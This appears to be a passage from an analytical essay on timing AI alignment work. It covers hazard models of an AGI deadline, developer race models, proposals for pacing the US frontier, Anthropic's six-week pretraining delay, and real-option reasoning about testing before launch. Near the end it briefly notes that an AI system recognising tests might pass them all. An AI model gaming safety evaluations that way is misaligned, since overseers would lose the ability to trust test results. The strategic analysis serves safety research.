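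McAleese's guess is much lower, but he was writing in 2022 about an ordinary year of research. The other two estimates are for a year in which developers make a large effort and have very capable AI to study and to help with the research. If safety research has become that much more productive, extra time is worth far more now than it was in 2022. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down for the same reason.

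One person in the discussion with Greenblatt gave at least a 15% chance that alignment is hard enough to need a pause of 10 to 30 years. Greenblatt put it at about 5%, but said that even 50% wouldn't change his priorities. A one-year pause is much easier to achieve than a 20-year one, and he thinks halving a 40% risk is a better goal than holding out for a risk below 5%. This argument depends on the shorter pause helping when alignment is only moderately hard, since a year would achieve little if alignment needs decades.

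Greenblatt's estimate gives a rough value for Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by six weeks. At his rate of progress, six weeks would reduce a 40% risk to about 37%. After allowing for the danger of waiting, at a deadline hazard of 0.20, the chance of success would rise from 60% to 61.6%. Anthropic moved only some of its staff to safety work for the delay, so the real gain is probably smaller.

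## Check whether the intervention also moves the deadline

All the calculations so far, including the estimate for Anthropic's six weeks, are based on a fixed deadline. But some interventions move it. For example, a tool that speeds up safety experiments may also help other developers train stronger models, which would make the deadline come sooner.

Suppose a change saves s years and brings the deadline a years closer. The plan is now in time only if the deadline would originally have fallen after T − s + a, so

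chance of winning = p × S(T − s + a)

The net saving, s − a, is what matters. In the example plan, saving a year raises the chance of winning from 22.0% to 26.8%. If the same change also brings the deadline half a year closer, the chance rises only to 24.3%. If it brings the deadline a year and a half closer, the chance falls to 19.9%, which is worse than leaving the plan unchanged.

Quality improvements can also bring the deadline closer. One that brings it a year closer has to add 8.9 percentage points to the success probability to compensate, the same as one that delays the plan by a year.

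A side effect may also raise the hazard for as long as the plan lasts. If the tool saves a year but raises the hazard from 0.20 to 0.25, the chance of winning is again 24.3%, and at 0.30 the gain is gone. Longer plans are more sensitive to an increase in the hazard. For a ten-year plan, a rise from 0.20 to 0.222 cancels the benefit of saving a year.

If a tool brings the deadline closer, the team using it keeps the time it saves, but every other alignment team loses time. Suppose the tool saves one team a year and brings the deadline a month closer. That team's chance of success rises by 4.4 percentage points, while the chance for each other team with a similar plan falls by about 0.36 points. With thirteen or more such teams, the expected number of successful plans falls. Counting successes this way exaggerates the harm if one success is enough for everybody, but a team that considers only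 its own schedule will still be too willing to use the tool.

### Safety research that also advances capabilities

A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and the added revenue can fund larger models. Soares thinks that most research of this kind does more harm than good, and he rejects the common defence that it advances alignment more than capabilities. In his toy model of serial work, research that speeds up only the parallel part saves no time, so it is a net loss if it advances capabilities even slightly.

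The same thing can happen in the example plan. A tool that speeds up only the computing setup, which has slack, doesn't shorten the plan. If the tool also brings the deadline two months closer, the chance of winning falls from 22.0% to 21.2%. If it instead shortened the whole plan by eight months, the team would gain six months overall, even with the earlier deadline. So "more" has to mean more months saved on the critical path.

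The main reply to Soares is that stronger models make safety work more productive. Researchers can study faults that weaker models don't have, and the models can do part of the research. Suppose a new model lets the team work twice as fast but brings the deadline a year closer. The plan now takes a year and a half, and its chance of winning rises to 24.3%. Any speed-up above 1.5-fold would justify the new model. But a team with only a year of work left can't gain, however much the model speeds it up, because it can save at most the year it loses from the deadline.

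Others care less about when superintelligence arrives than about how long people have between seeing roughly what AGI will look like and facing a superintelligence. If developers deploy systems close to the limit of what is technically possible, there may be fewer sudden jumps, and that period may be longer.

Neither reply shows that safety researchers should advance capabilities themselves. They can get much of the benefit from more compute and from earlier access to models their company has already built, with less risk of speeding up anyone else.

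### How rivals respond

The first developer to build a dangerous system sets the deadline for everybody. If the leading developer slows down by six months and its nearest rival is two months behind, the deadline moves by only two months, unless the rival slows down too. Carlsmith calls using that two-month lead for safety "burning a lead".

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

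If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the two most capable teams matter. Let Δ be the capability gap between them and e the level of enmity. When the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore tries to win if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader has to keep s at or below Δ/e to stay ahead. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%.

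Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the two most capable teams are then likely to be closer together. Information about capabilities also makes it more dangerous. Cutting safety makes a team's AI more dangerous in every race it wins, but the team gains from the cut only if the race is close. A team that knows nobody's capability, not even its own, must decide without knowing whether the race is close. If it can see a rival just behind it, it has more reason to cut safety.

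With full enmity and capabilities spread evenly over a range, the chance of disaster works out as follows:

| Teams | Range of capabilities | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know everybody's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 45% |

When the range is 1, taking risks can make up for any lack of skill, but when it is 4, skill usually decides the race and teams have less reason to cut safety.

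*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make the race riskier. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed when it has more competitors. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe when the market is below the critical size, but raises it when the market is larger. A manager who wants to donate computing power to a developer's safety team should therefore ask how many firms are competing, because the developer can respond by moving its own computing power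 to speed.

In the same model, a firm has some reason to slow down first, because competitors should also slow down if its commitment is credible. It is less clear by how much, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that they match only part of the slowdown, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

Firms can also react to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

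Suppose the firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. If they keep pace with safety instead, each gives up half of that growth, or 10 percentage points a year. Both are better off pacing together than racing together if racing exposes them to a hazard of more than about 0.10 a year. They may still race, because a firm that races alone can gain at its rival's expense. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the hazard is low, and unstable when the hazard is high. In between, both racing and pacing are stable.

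A game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three zones. Two safe players earn 59 points each, and two unsafe players earn 68 each. When only one plays unsafe, that player earns 121.6 and the safe one earns 5.4. A disaster can wipe out an unsafe player's points. A player who expects a safe opponent should therefore play safe once the risk of disaster exceeds 51.5%, the level at which unsafe play also averages 59 points (121.6 × 0.485). If they expect an unsafe opponent, they should play unsafe until the risk exceeds 92.1%. Between those levels, each player should match the move they expect from the other.

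Carlsmith compares this middle zone to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, and anyone who doubts that the others will take part hunts a hare instead. He contrasts it with the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does. In a stag hunt, a country that assumes its rival will race can cause the race it feared. But Carlsmith warns that a developer who doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless.

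In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to sustain when firms can see each other's capabilities, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't change it in response to rivals. Publishing what developers have built is therefore more likely to postpone the deadline if rivals have time to respond to each other.

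Alignment research can change how firms behave. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours pacing, while a lower hazard favours racing. A method that makes it less dangerous to run ahead of safety could therefore lead firms to race, which would offset some of the method's benefit.

Amodei believes a leading developer can also get its rivals to adopt safer practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He is judging his own company's strategy, though, and rivals can more easily copy a practice that attracts staff than a delay that loses them customers.

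### The case for buying time

Postponing the deadline is a third kind of intervention, alongside speeding up the plan and making it more likely to work. Postponing it by a year raises the example plan's chance of winning to 26.8%, the same as saving a year would, but it also helps every other alignment team.

In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that 40% to 60% of alignment researchers should work on buying time. They thought that about 20% were doing so. They recommended explaining the risks to people at AI companies, turning theoretical worries into experiments, and developing evaluations that might persuade a company to hold back a dangerous model.

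One reason they gave was that the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as productive as a typical one, so a typical researcher could do more good by giving the best ones extra time. Another was that the last year before AGI would be the most useful one to extend, because the field would then be larger and know more about the systems it had to align. With AI assistants, they thought, a year of research could plausibly be five to ten times as valuable as a year in 2022. An evaluation that stops a company just before deployment adds time at this late stage, while slowing all research a little mostly adds time earlier.

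One objection to switching from alignment research to buying time is that far more people are working to advance AI capabilities. A critic guessed that there were about 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing capabilities, and concluded that someone would have to be 100 times better at buying time than at alignment research to justify the switch.

A defender replied that an average researcher among 300 does 1/300 of the alignment work. To do as much good by delaying the deadline, that person has to postpone it by 1/300 of a year, or about 29 hours, for every year they spend on it. But if 30,000 people contribute equally to AI progress, persuading one of them to stop for a year gains only about 18 minutes, so it takes 100 of them to gain 29 hours. If only 3,000 people advance the frontier, it takes ten. Persuading individuals is therefore a slow way to delay the deadline, but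 an evaluation or a law that makes a whole company wait could easily gain more than a day.

Companies also have a financial reason to resist requests to wait, though they would probably welcome an alignment method that was cheap to install. Waiting costs them money, and more people lose by it as the industry grows.

Larsen considered the strongest objection to be that a less careful developer might build AGI first if the most careful ones slow down. The essay estimated that the leading companies were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. It accepted some of this risk because it attributed most of the danger to having no solution to alignment at all. Someone who thinks a solution is close, and worries more about whether developers will use it, should give the objection more weight.

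### Four ways to pace development

Rules that bind every developer in a country avoid part of this problem. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the US government:

| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause | Companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers | They could stockpile training data for later |
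| Minimum shares of compute | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when AI is less dangerous |
| An age limit on AI researchers | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors have to recognise which work counts as AI research |
| A ceiling on risk | Each company must keep existential risk below 1% a month | Assessors have to judge the risk while companies press them for a low figure |

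The group suggested starting with the pause as a stopgap, then moving to either the compute shares or the age limit, and finally to the ceiling on risk. Publishing the results makes the compute shares easier to enforce. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but a company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

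In August, the group thought the ceiling on risk was the best option if the government could implement it well, because it rewards a company for slowing down only when slowing down makes its work safer. By December, the group was arguing that the ceiling was not the right way to pace "right now". In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) also prefers a cap on compute for AI research to Amodei's proposal to block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities.

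How long any of these options can postpone the deadline depends on the American lead over China. The group puts the lead in raw capabilities at about four to eight months, but it expects China to need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn much from American models and algorithms. Domestic rules could therefore postpone the deadline by roughly a year before the United States had to speed up again. An international agreement might postpone it by years or even decades.

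Pacing early could use up the lead before the most dangerous period. But a lead helps little if China can steal the models. The group thinks slowing down while improving security quickly might even leave the United States further ahead when AI becomes superhuman.

If the deadline moves back by at least three years, the example plan is sure to finish in time and has a 40% chance of success. Any further delay helps only if the team uses it to improve the method. With five extra years, the team could spend two on improvements after finishing the plan. If each of those years removed a third of the remaining risk, the plan's chance of success would rise to 73%.

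This is close to the disagreement between Lifland and Amodei. Lifland doesn't think researchers are just a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI doing much of the work. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the government negotiates with China. Amodei also supports international coordination but opposes a halt, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

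### What six weeks' delay does to the deadline

Anthropic chose to postpone its next model. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. According to Lotz, he also said the company would postpone the training further if necessary.

The delay barely moves the deadline. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic is postponing a training run, but its research continues. A shift of 2 to 3 days raises the example plan's chance of winning by about 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if the deadline moved by the full six weeks.

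Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), the effect of such waits is also modest, because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The table shows how much each measure would help the example plan if its deadline moved by the estimated delay:

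| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Rise in the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | 0.03 points |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 0.3 points |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days | 0.4 points |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Lifland) | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | 1.3–1.9 points |
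| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days | 1.6 points |

In his figures for the waits, Lifland assumes that developers keep to them throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock point out that even on this assumption, the longer wait is much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped to gain.

Almost all the value of the six weeks must therefore come from what Anthropic does with them. Better security could matter most. Theft accounted for 0.08 of the example's hazard of 0.20 a year in the earlier breakdown, and halving theft's share would raise the chance of winning from 22.0% to 24.8%.

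Some people doubt that the delay set Anthropic back much. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that if the pause were a sham, an employee would probably expose it after such a public statement.

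A third reader explains why Anthropic doesn't simply stop. If things would go well 80% of the time with Anthropic in the lead and 60% of the time with a rival in the lead, stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. Stopping would improve the odds only if rivals responded by becoming careful enough to raise their own figure above 80%.

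## Guard against wrong estimates

Many numbers in these comparisons could be badly wrong. Forecasts from late 2026 imply hazards from 0.05 to 0.92 a year, and guesses about how much risk a year of safety work removes differ even more. A manager who distrusts an estimate can try to improve it before choosing, but the deadline may arrive first.

### Why it can pay to wait

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of wild land. A government that builds on the land can't restore it if it later learns that people valued it more as wilderness, whereas a government that waits can still build if it learns that they didn't. The chance to learn is therefore an extra reason to wait, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD explains that it arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the choice is irreversible and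 the decision-maker can still learn more.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with even odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings in expected revenue worth $1,100 today, for an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is $386 in today's money. Waiting gives up a year's sales, but it avoids spending $800 on a factory that would be worth only $550 if the price fell.

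Now suppose a rival might take the whole market during that year, but only if the firm hasn't built yet. The firm should build now if the chance of this is above 22% (a hazard of about 0.25 a year). Pindyck notes that irreversibility matters less when delay is more costly.

The firm is like an investor with a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Economists therefore call the right to make an investment a real option. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) studies a firm that can pay a cost F at any time for a project whose value V changes randomly. It finds that under reasonable assumptions, the firm should wait until V is twice F. A firm that invests as soon as V exceeds F gives up the chance to avoid the project if V then falls.

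In their 1982 draft, McDonald and Siegel also let the project's value drop to zero on an unknown date, for example because someone else launches a better product. If V otherwise has no upward or downward trend, the firm should invest when

V/F = ε/(ε − 1), where ε = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2(r + λ)/σ²)

Here r is the interest rate, λ is the yearly hazard of the drop, and σ² is the variance of the yearly growth in V. If r and σ² are both 0.02 and λ is 0, the firm should wait until V/F reaches 2. Raising λ to 0.20 lowers this threshold to 1.24, and raising it to 0.60 lowers the threshold to 1.14. The risk of losing the opportunity therefore removes most of the reason to wait.

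Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, developed these ideas into a general theory of investment. They stress that waiting brings better but never complete information, so a firm can't justify waiting until it is certain.

### Which assumptions fail for alignment

Option-pricing methods rely on market prices. In Pindyck's example, an investor could own the right to build the factory and also sell 8.5 widgets short, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later. Gains on one would offset losses on the other, so the investor would end up with the same amount whether the price of widgets rose or fell. The value of the right to build can then be calculated from the price of widgets, without estimating how much investors dislike the risk.

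No traded asset rises and falls with the chance that an alignment method works. Pindyck's alternative is to calculate each strategy's expected result and choose the best, which gives the same $386 in the factory example. An alignment team can do this, but it has to estimate the probabilities itself, and any errors in them will affect the answer.

The firm in McDonald and Siegel's model also knows what its project is worth today and learns more just by watching that value change. An alignment team can't observe its success probability directly, so if it waits a year without running informative experiments, it may learn nothing.

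The other difference is that waiting can also be irreversible. McDonald and Siegel begin their draft with a government that might build a canal through the Everglades. The government can postpone the canal and still build it later, but an alignment team that postpones its plan may lose the chance to use it. The hazard λ accounts for this risk only if the team estimates λ well. If the opportunity expires on a known date, there is usually no exact formula, so the team has to work backwards from that date numerically.

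### Testing before choosing a plan

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. A team has a quick plan that it can use now, and a deep plan that takes two years longer. They work with these probabilities if they are ready in time:

| Plan | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 80% | 10% |
| Deep | 90% | 60% |

The team can also spend half a year on a test that reveals whether alignment is easy or hard, and then choose a plan. The team has no fallback and cannot try again if a quick plan fails.

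At a hazard of 0.20 a year, the deep plan has a 67% chance of being ready in time. On an easy problem, it succeeds 60.3% of the time, compared with 80% for the quick plan. On a hard problem, it succeeds 40.2% of the time, compared with 10%. A team that knew which case it faced would therefore use the quick plan on easy problems and the deep plan on hard ones, and would succeed 60.1% of the time on average. Waiting half a year for the test reduces this to 54.4%. The same calculation at a hazard of 0.60 gives a very different result:

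| Strategy | Chance of success at h = 0.20 | Chance of success at h = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the quick plan | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Commit to the deep plan | 50.3% | 22.6% |
| Test first | 54.4% | 36.3% |

At the lower hazard, knowing the answer would add 9.8 percentage points if it took no time, and waiting for it subtracts only 5.7. At the higher hazard, the answer would add 4.0 points, because the deep plan is usually late anyway, and waiting subtracts 12.7. In that case, the team should use the quick plan at once, even though it has only a 10% chance of working if alignment turns out to be hard.

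Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who is waiting anyway. If the team waited half a year without running the test, its chance of success at the lower hazard would be 45.5%, so the test adds 8.9 points. Dixit and Pindyck's option value also subtracts the loss from delaying, which leaves 4.1 points. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the two measures are related, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) derives the exact relation.

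The 4.1-point figure is the relevant one for a team deciding whether to delay. The 8.9-point figure applies if the team has to wait anyway, perhaps for processors, and is deciding whether to run the test during the wait.

The test is useful only because the team can't recover from a failure. If the team would notice a failed quick plan before it did harm, the team could use the quick plan now and switch to the deep plan if necessary. At a hazard of 0.20, this approach would succeed 69.1% of the time. The team would start with the quick plan whether alignment was easy or hard, so the test would waste half a year.

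### When the hazard itself is uncertain

The best strategy depends on whether the hazard is 0.20 or 0.60, and the team may not know which is right. One way to choose is to look at regret, which is how far a strategy falls short of the best one for a given hazard:

| Strategy | Regret at h = 0.20 | Regret at h = 0.60 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the quick plan | 9.4 points | 0 | 9.4 points |
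| Commit to the deep plan | 4.1 points | 22.4 points | 22.4 points |
| Test first | 0 | 8.7 points | 8.7 points |

Testing first has the smallest maximum regret, so by this measure it is the most robust of the three strategies. The quick plan is almost as good, while the deep plan is a serious mistake if the hazard is high.

If the team can put probabilities on the two hazards, it can calculate expected values instead. With even odds, testing first succeeds 45.4% of the time and the quick plan 45.0%. The team should test first as long as the higher hazard is less than 52% likely to be correct. It shouldn't use the average hazard of 0.40, because at that value the quick plan looks slightly better.

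If the team thinks the higher hazard is 80% likely, the quick plan still succeeds 45.0% of the time, but testing first now succeeds only 39.9% of the time. Testing first remains the least-regret choice because the regret calculation doesn't use probabilities. A team that trusts its 80% estimate would lower its chance of success by about five percentage points by testing first.

A team should therefore prefer the highest expected value when it can defend its probabilities. Least regret is more useful when it can't, or when the people who have to agree hold very different probabilities. If half the board is sure that the hazard is 0.20 and the other half is sure that it is 0.60, both can accept the test knowing that it will do at most 8.7 points worse than the best strategy. Least regret is also a reasonable way to choose between strategies with nearly equal expected values.

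The regret rule can let an unlikely case decide the result. Adding a hazard of 1.0 a year to the list raises the largest regret from testing to 17.7 points and makes the quick plan the least-regret choice. Adding a hazard of 0.05 instead raises the quick plan's largest regret to 22.9 points. The team therefore has to agree on a plausible range of hazards before it calculates regrets.

These results also depend on the quick plan being ready now. If it took three years, like the example plan, and the deep plan took five, the largest regrets would be 5.2 points for the quick plan, 3.7 for the deep plan and 1.4 for testing first. Testing would have the higher expected value unless the chance of the higher hazard was above 78%. At the higher hazard, even the quick plan would usually be too late, so the team should pay more attention to the lower hazard, where its choice makes more difference.

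### When more uncertainty makes flexibility less valuable

A financial option is usually worth more when the share price is more uncertain, because the owner gains if the price rises a lot but can decline to buy if it falls. McDonald and Siegel found the same for the option to invest, at least when investors don't mind risk. This doesn't necessarily mean that a team should keep more options open when it knows less about alignment.

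Huchzermeier and Loch (2001), in *Project Management Under Risk*, showed that more uncertainty doesn't always make flexibility more valuable in research and development. In their model, managers can abandon a project partway through or act to improve it. The uncertainty can come from the market payoff, budget, product performance, customers' performance requirements, or schedule. More uncertainty can make flexibility less valuable if managers learn the outcome only after their last decision. It can also make them less likely to use their flexibility.

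More uncertainty about the future can also make waiting less useful in the alignment example. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that, after the test, a change in how developers build AI turns an easy problem into a hard one, or the reverse. Easy and hard are still equally likely overall, so the quick and deep plans do as well as before. But the test result is now right for the final system only three-quarters of the time. At a hazard of 0.20, the chance of success from testing first falls from 54.4% to 48.7%, which is worse than committing to the deep plan.

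Santiago and Vakili (2005), in *On the Value of Flexibility in R&D Projects*, re-examined the question using Huchzermeier and Loch's model. They found no general rule for the effect of uncertainty about development or market requirements. More uncertainty about the market payoff raises either the value of the whole project or the value of flexibility, but not necessarily both.

An earlier version, *Value of Flexibility in Managing R&D Projects Revisited* (2004), includes examples in which managers don't know how good a product has to be. As that uncertainty grows, the value of flexibility can rise or fall. In one example, flexibility is worth nothing when the requirement is almost certain, 13.0 when its standard deviation is 3, and 12.7 when it is 4. In another, the value falls from 4.8 to 4.6 and then rises to 12.8.

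A team therefore can't justify a delay just by pointing to uncertainty. It has to say what it expects to learn, whether it will learn it in time to change course, and what it would then do differently.

### Letting test results set the launch date

The test in the example gives one decisive result, but real safety tests usually produce weaker evidence, a little at a time. The safety-testing model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers this case. Unlike Bostrom's other models, it separates work that makes a system safer from tests that reveal how safe it is.

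The developer doesn't know, when it first has a system capable of AGI, the risk that launching the system would cause a catastrophe. The risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then reduces the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. The developer runs a test each time this work cuts the remaining risk by another 20%. If the risk at that moment is r, the system fails the test with probability r and otherwise passes.

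The developer uses each test result to revise the probabilities of the seven starting levels. Before any work, the average risk is 50%. By the time of the first test, safety work has lowered it to 40%. The estimate drops to about 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails. After a second round of work and a second test, the estimate would be 13% if the system had passed both tests, but still 56% if it had failed both. A developer willing to launch at a 20% risk would go ahead after two passes but not after one.

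Such a test can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because the system will probably pass in both cases. It is better at identifying terrible systems, which tend to fail repeatedly.

Bostrom calculates the best policy by working backwards from the end of a long period. At each step, the developer compares launching now with waiting for more safety work and perhaps another test result. Under this policy, the developer launches early after repeated passes and waits longer after repeated failures. In most scenarios, the expected delay is short but greater than zero.

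For comparison, Bostrom also finds the best fixed pause for a developer that starts with the same seven possibilities but runs no tests. Testing improves the expected outcome in every scenario, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. The percentage improvements look small, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that researchers could also use real tests to decide what to work on next.

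The model probably makes repeated passes look too reassuring, though, because it assumes each result is independent once the risk is known. A system that recognises tests might pass them all. Bostrom also warns that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

### Find the estimate that could change the choice

A team can see which estimates matter by changing each one until a different strategy becomes the best. This is a simple form of sensitivity analysis. In the example with a hazard of 0.20, testing first stays the best strategy within these ranges:

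| Estimate | Value in the example | Range in which testing first is best |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline hazard | 0.20 a year | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| Chance that alignment is easy | 50% | 24% to 78% |
| Length of the test | 6 months | Up to about 10.7 months |
| Accuracy of the test | 100% | At least 82% |
| Extra time for the deep plan | 2 years | 1.4 to 5.6 years |
| Deep plan's chance of working on a hard problem | 60% | At least 29% |

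The team should commit to the deep plan if the hazard is below 0.10 and to the quick plan if it is above 0.37. The choice stays the same even if the deep plan is only half as likely to work on a hard problem as the team thinks, so further research on that probability can wait.

Two errors that wouldn't change the answer separately can change it together. If the hazard is 0.30 and the test takes ten months, both estimates are within their ranges, but testing first succeeds 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the quick plan. The team should also try combinations of errors that are likely to occur together. For example, if AI progress is faster than expected, the hazard may be higher and the test may become outdated sooner.

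The team should first investigate an estimate that could plausibly be outside its range and that they can improve with little effort. Here that is probably the hazard, because the late-2026 forecasts range from below 0.10 to above 0.37 and could therefore support any of the three strategies.

If hazards of 0.20 and 0.60 were equally likely, finding out which was right before choosing would raise the chance of success from 45.4% to 49.7%. Waiting to see whether the deadline arrives provides little evidence, since half a year without it lowers the chance that the higher hazard is correct only from 50% to 45%. Measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research could provide more evidence in less time.

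The team can also make its choice less sensitive to errors by starting the deep plan while the test is running, if it has enough people. The test then causes no delay if alignment turns out to be hard. At a hazard of 0.20, this strategy succeeds 56.3% of the time, and it is the best choice for hazards between about 0.08 and 0.43. The wider range may justify the extra staff.

Once the team has chosen, it should write down what would make it reconsider. It could review the hazard every three months, since forecasts have sometimes moved by more than a year in that time. It should also hold an immediate review if a new estimate crosses 0.37, if the test turns out to be less than 82% accurate, or if a rival's progress makes a much earlier deadline likely.

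A review should compare only what remains to be done. Suppose the team committed to the deep plan without testing, kept the quick plan ready, and then learned that the hazard had risen to 0.60. The team should switch to the quick plan if the deep plan still needs more than about ten months, and otherwise finish the deep plan. But if the team has also learned that alignment is hard, it should finish the deep plan even if a year of work remains, because the deep plan would have a 33% chance of success, compared with 10% for the quick plan.

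Delays need a review date too. When a test overruns, the time already spent can't be recovered, so another few months may look worthwhile every time the team considers it. Bostrom describes a similar danger in launch decisions, where people think "not today" each time the date comes round. Before the test begins, the team should decide how many months it may take and which plan to use if the answer is still unclear by then. It should allow more time only if it has new evidence that the test will soon finish.
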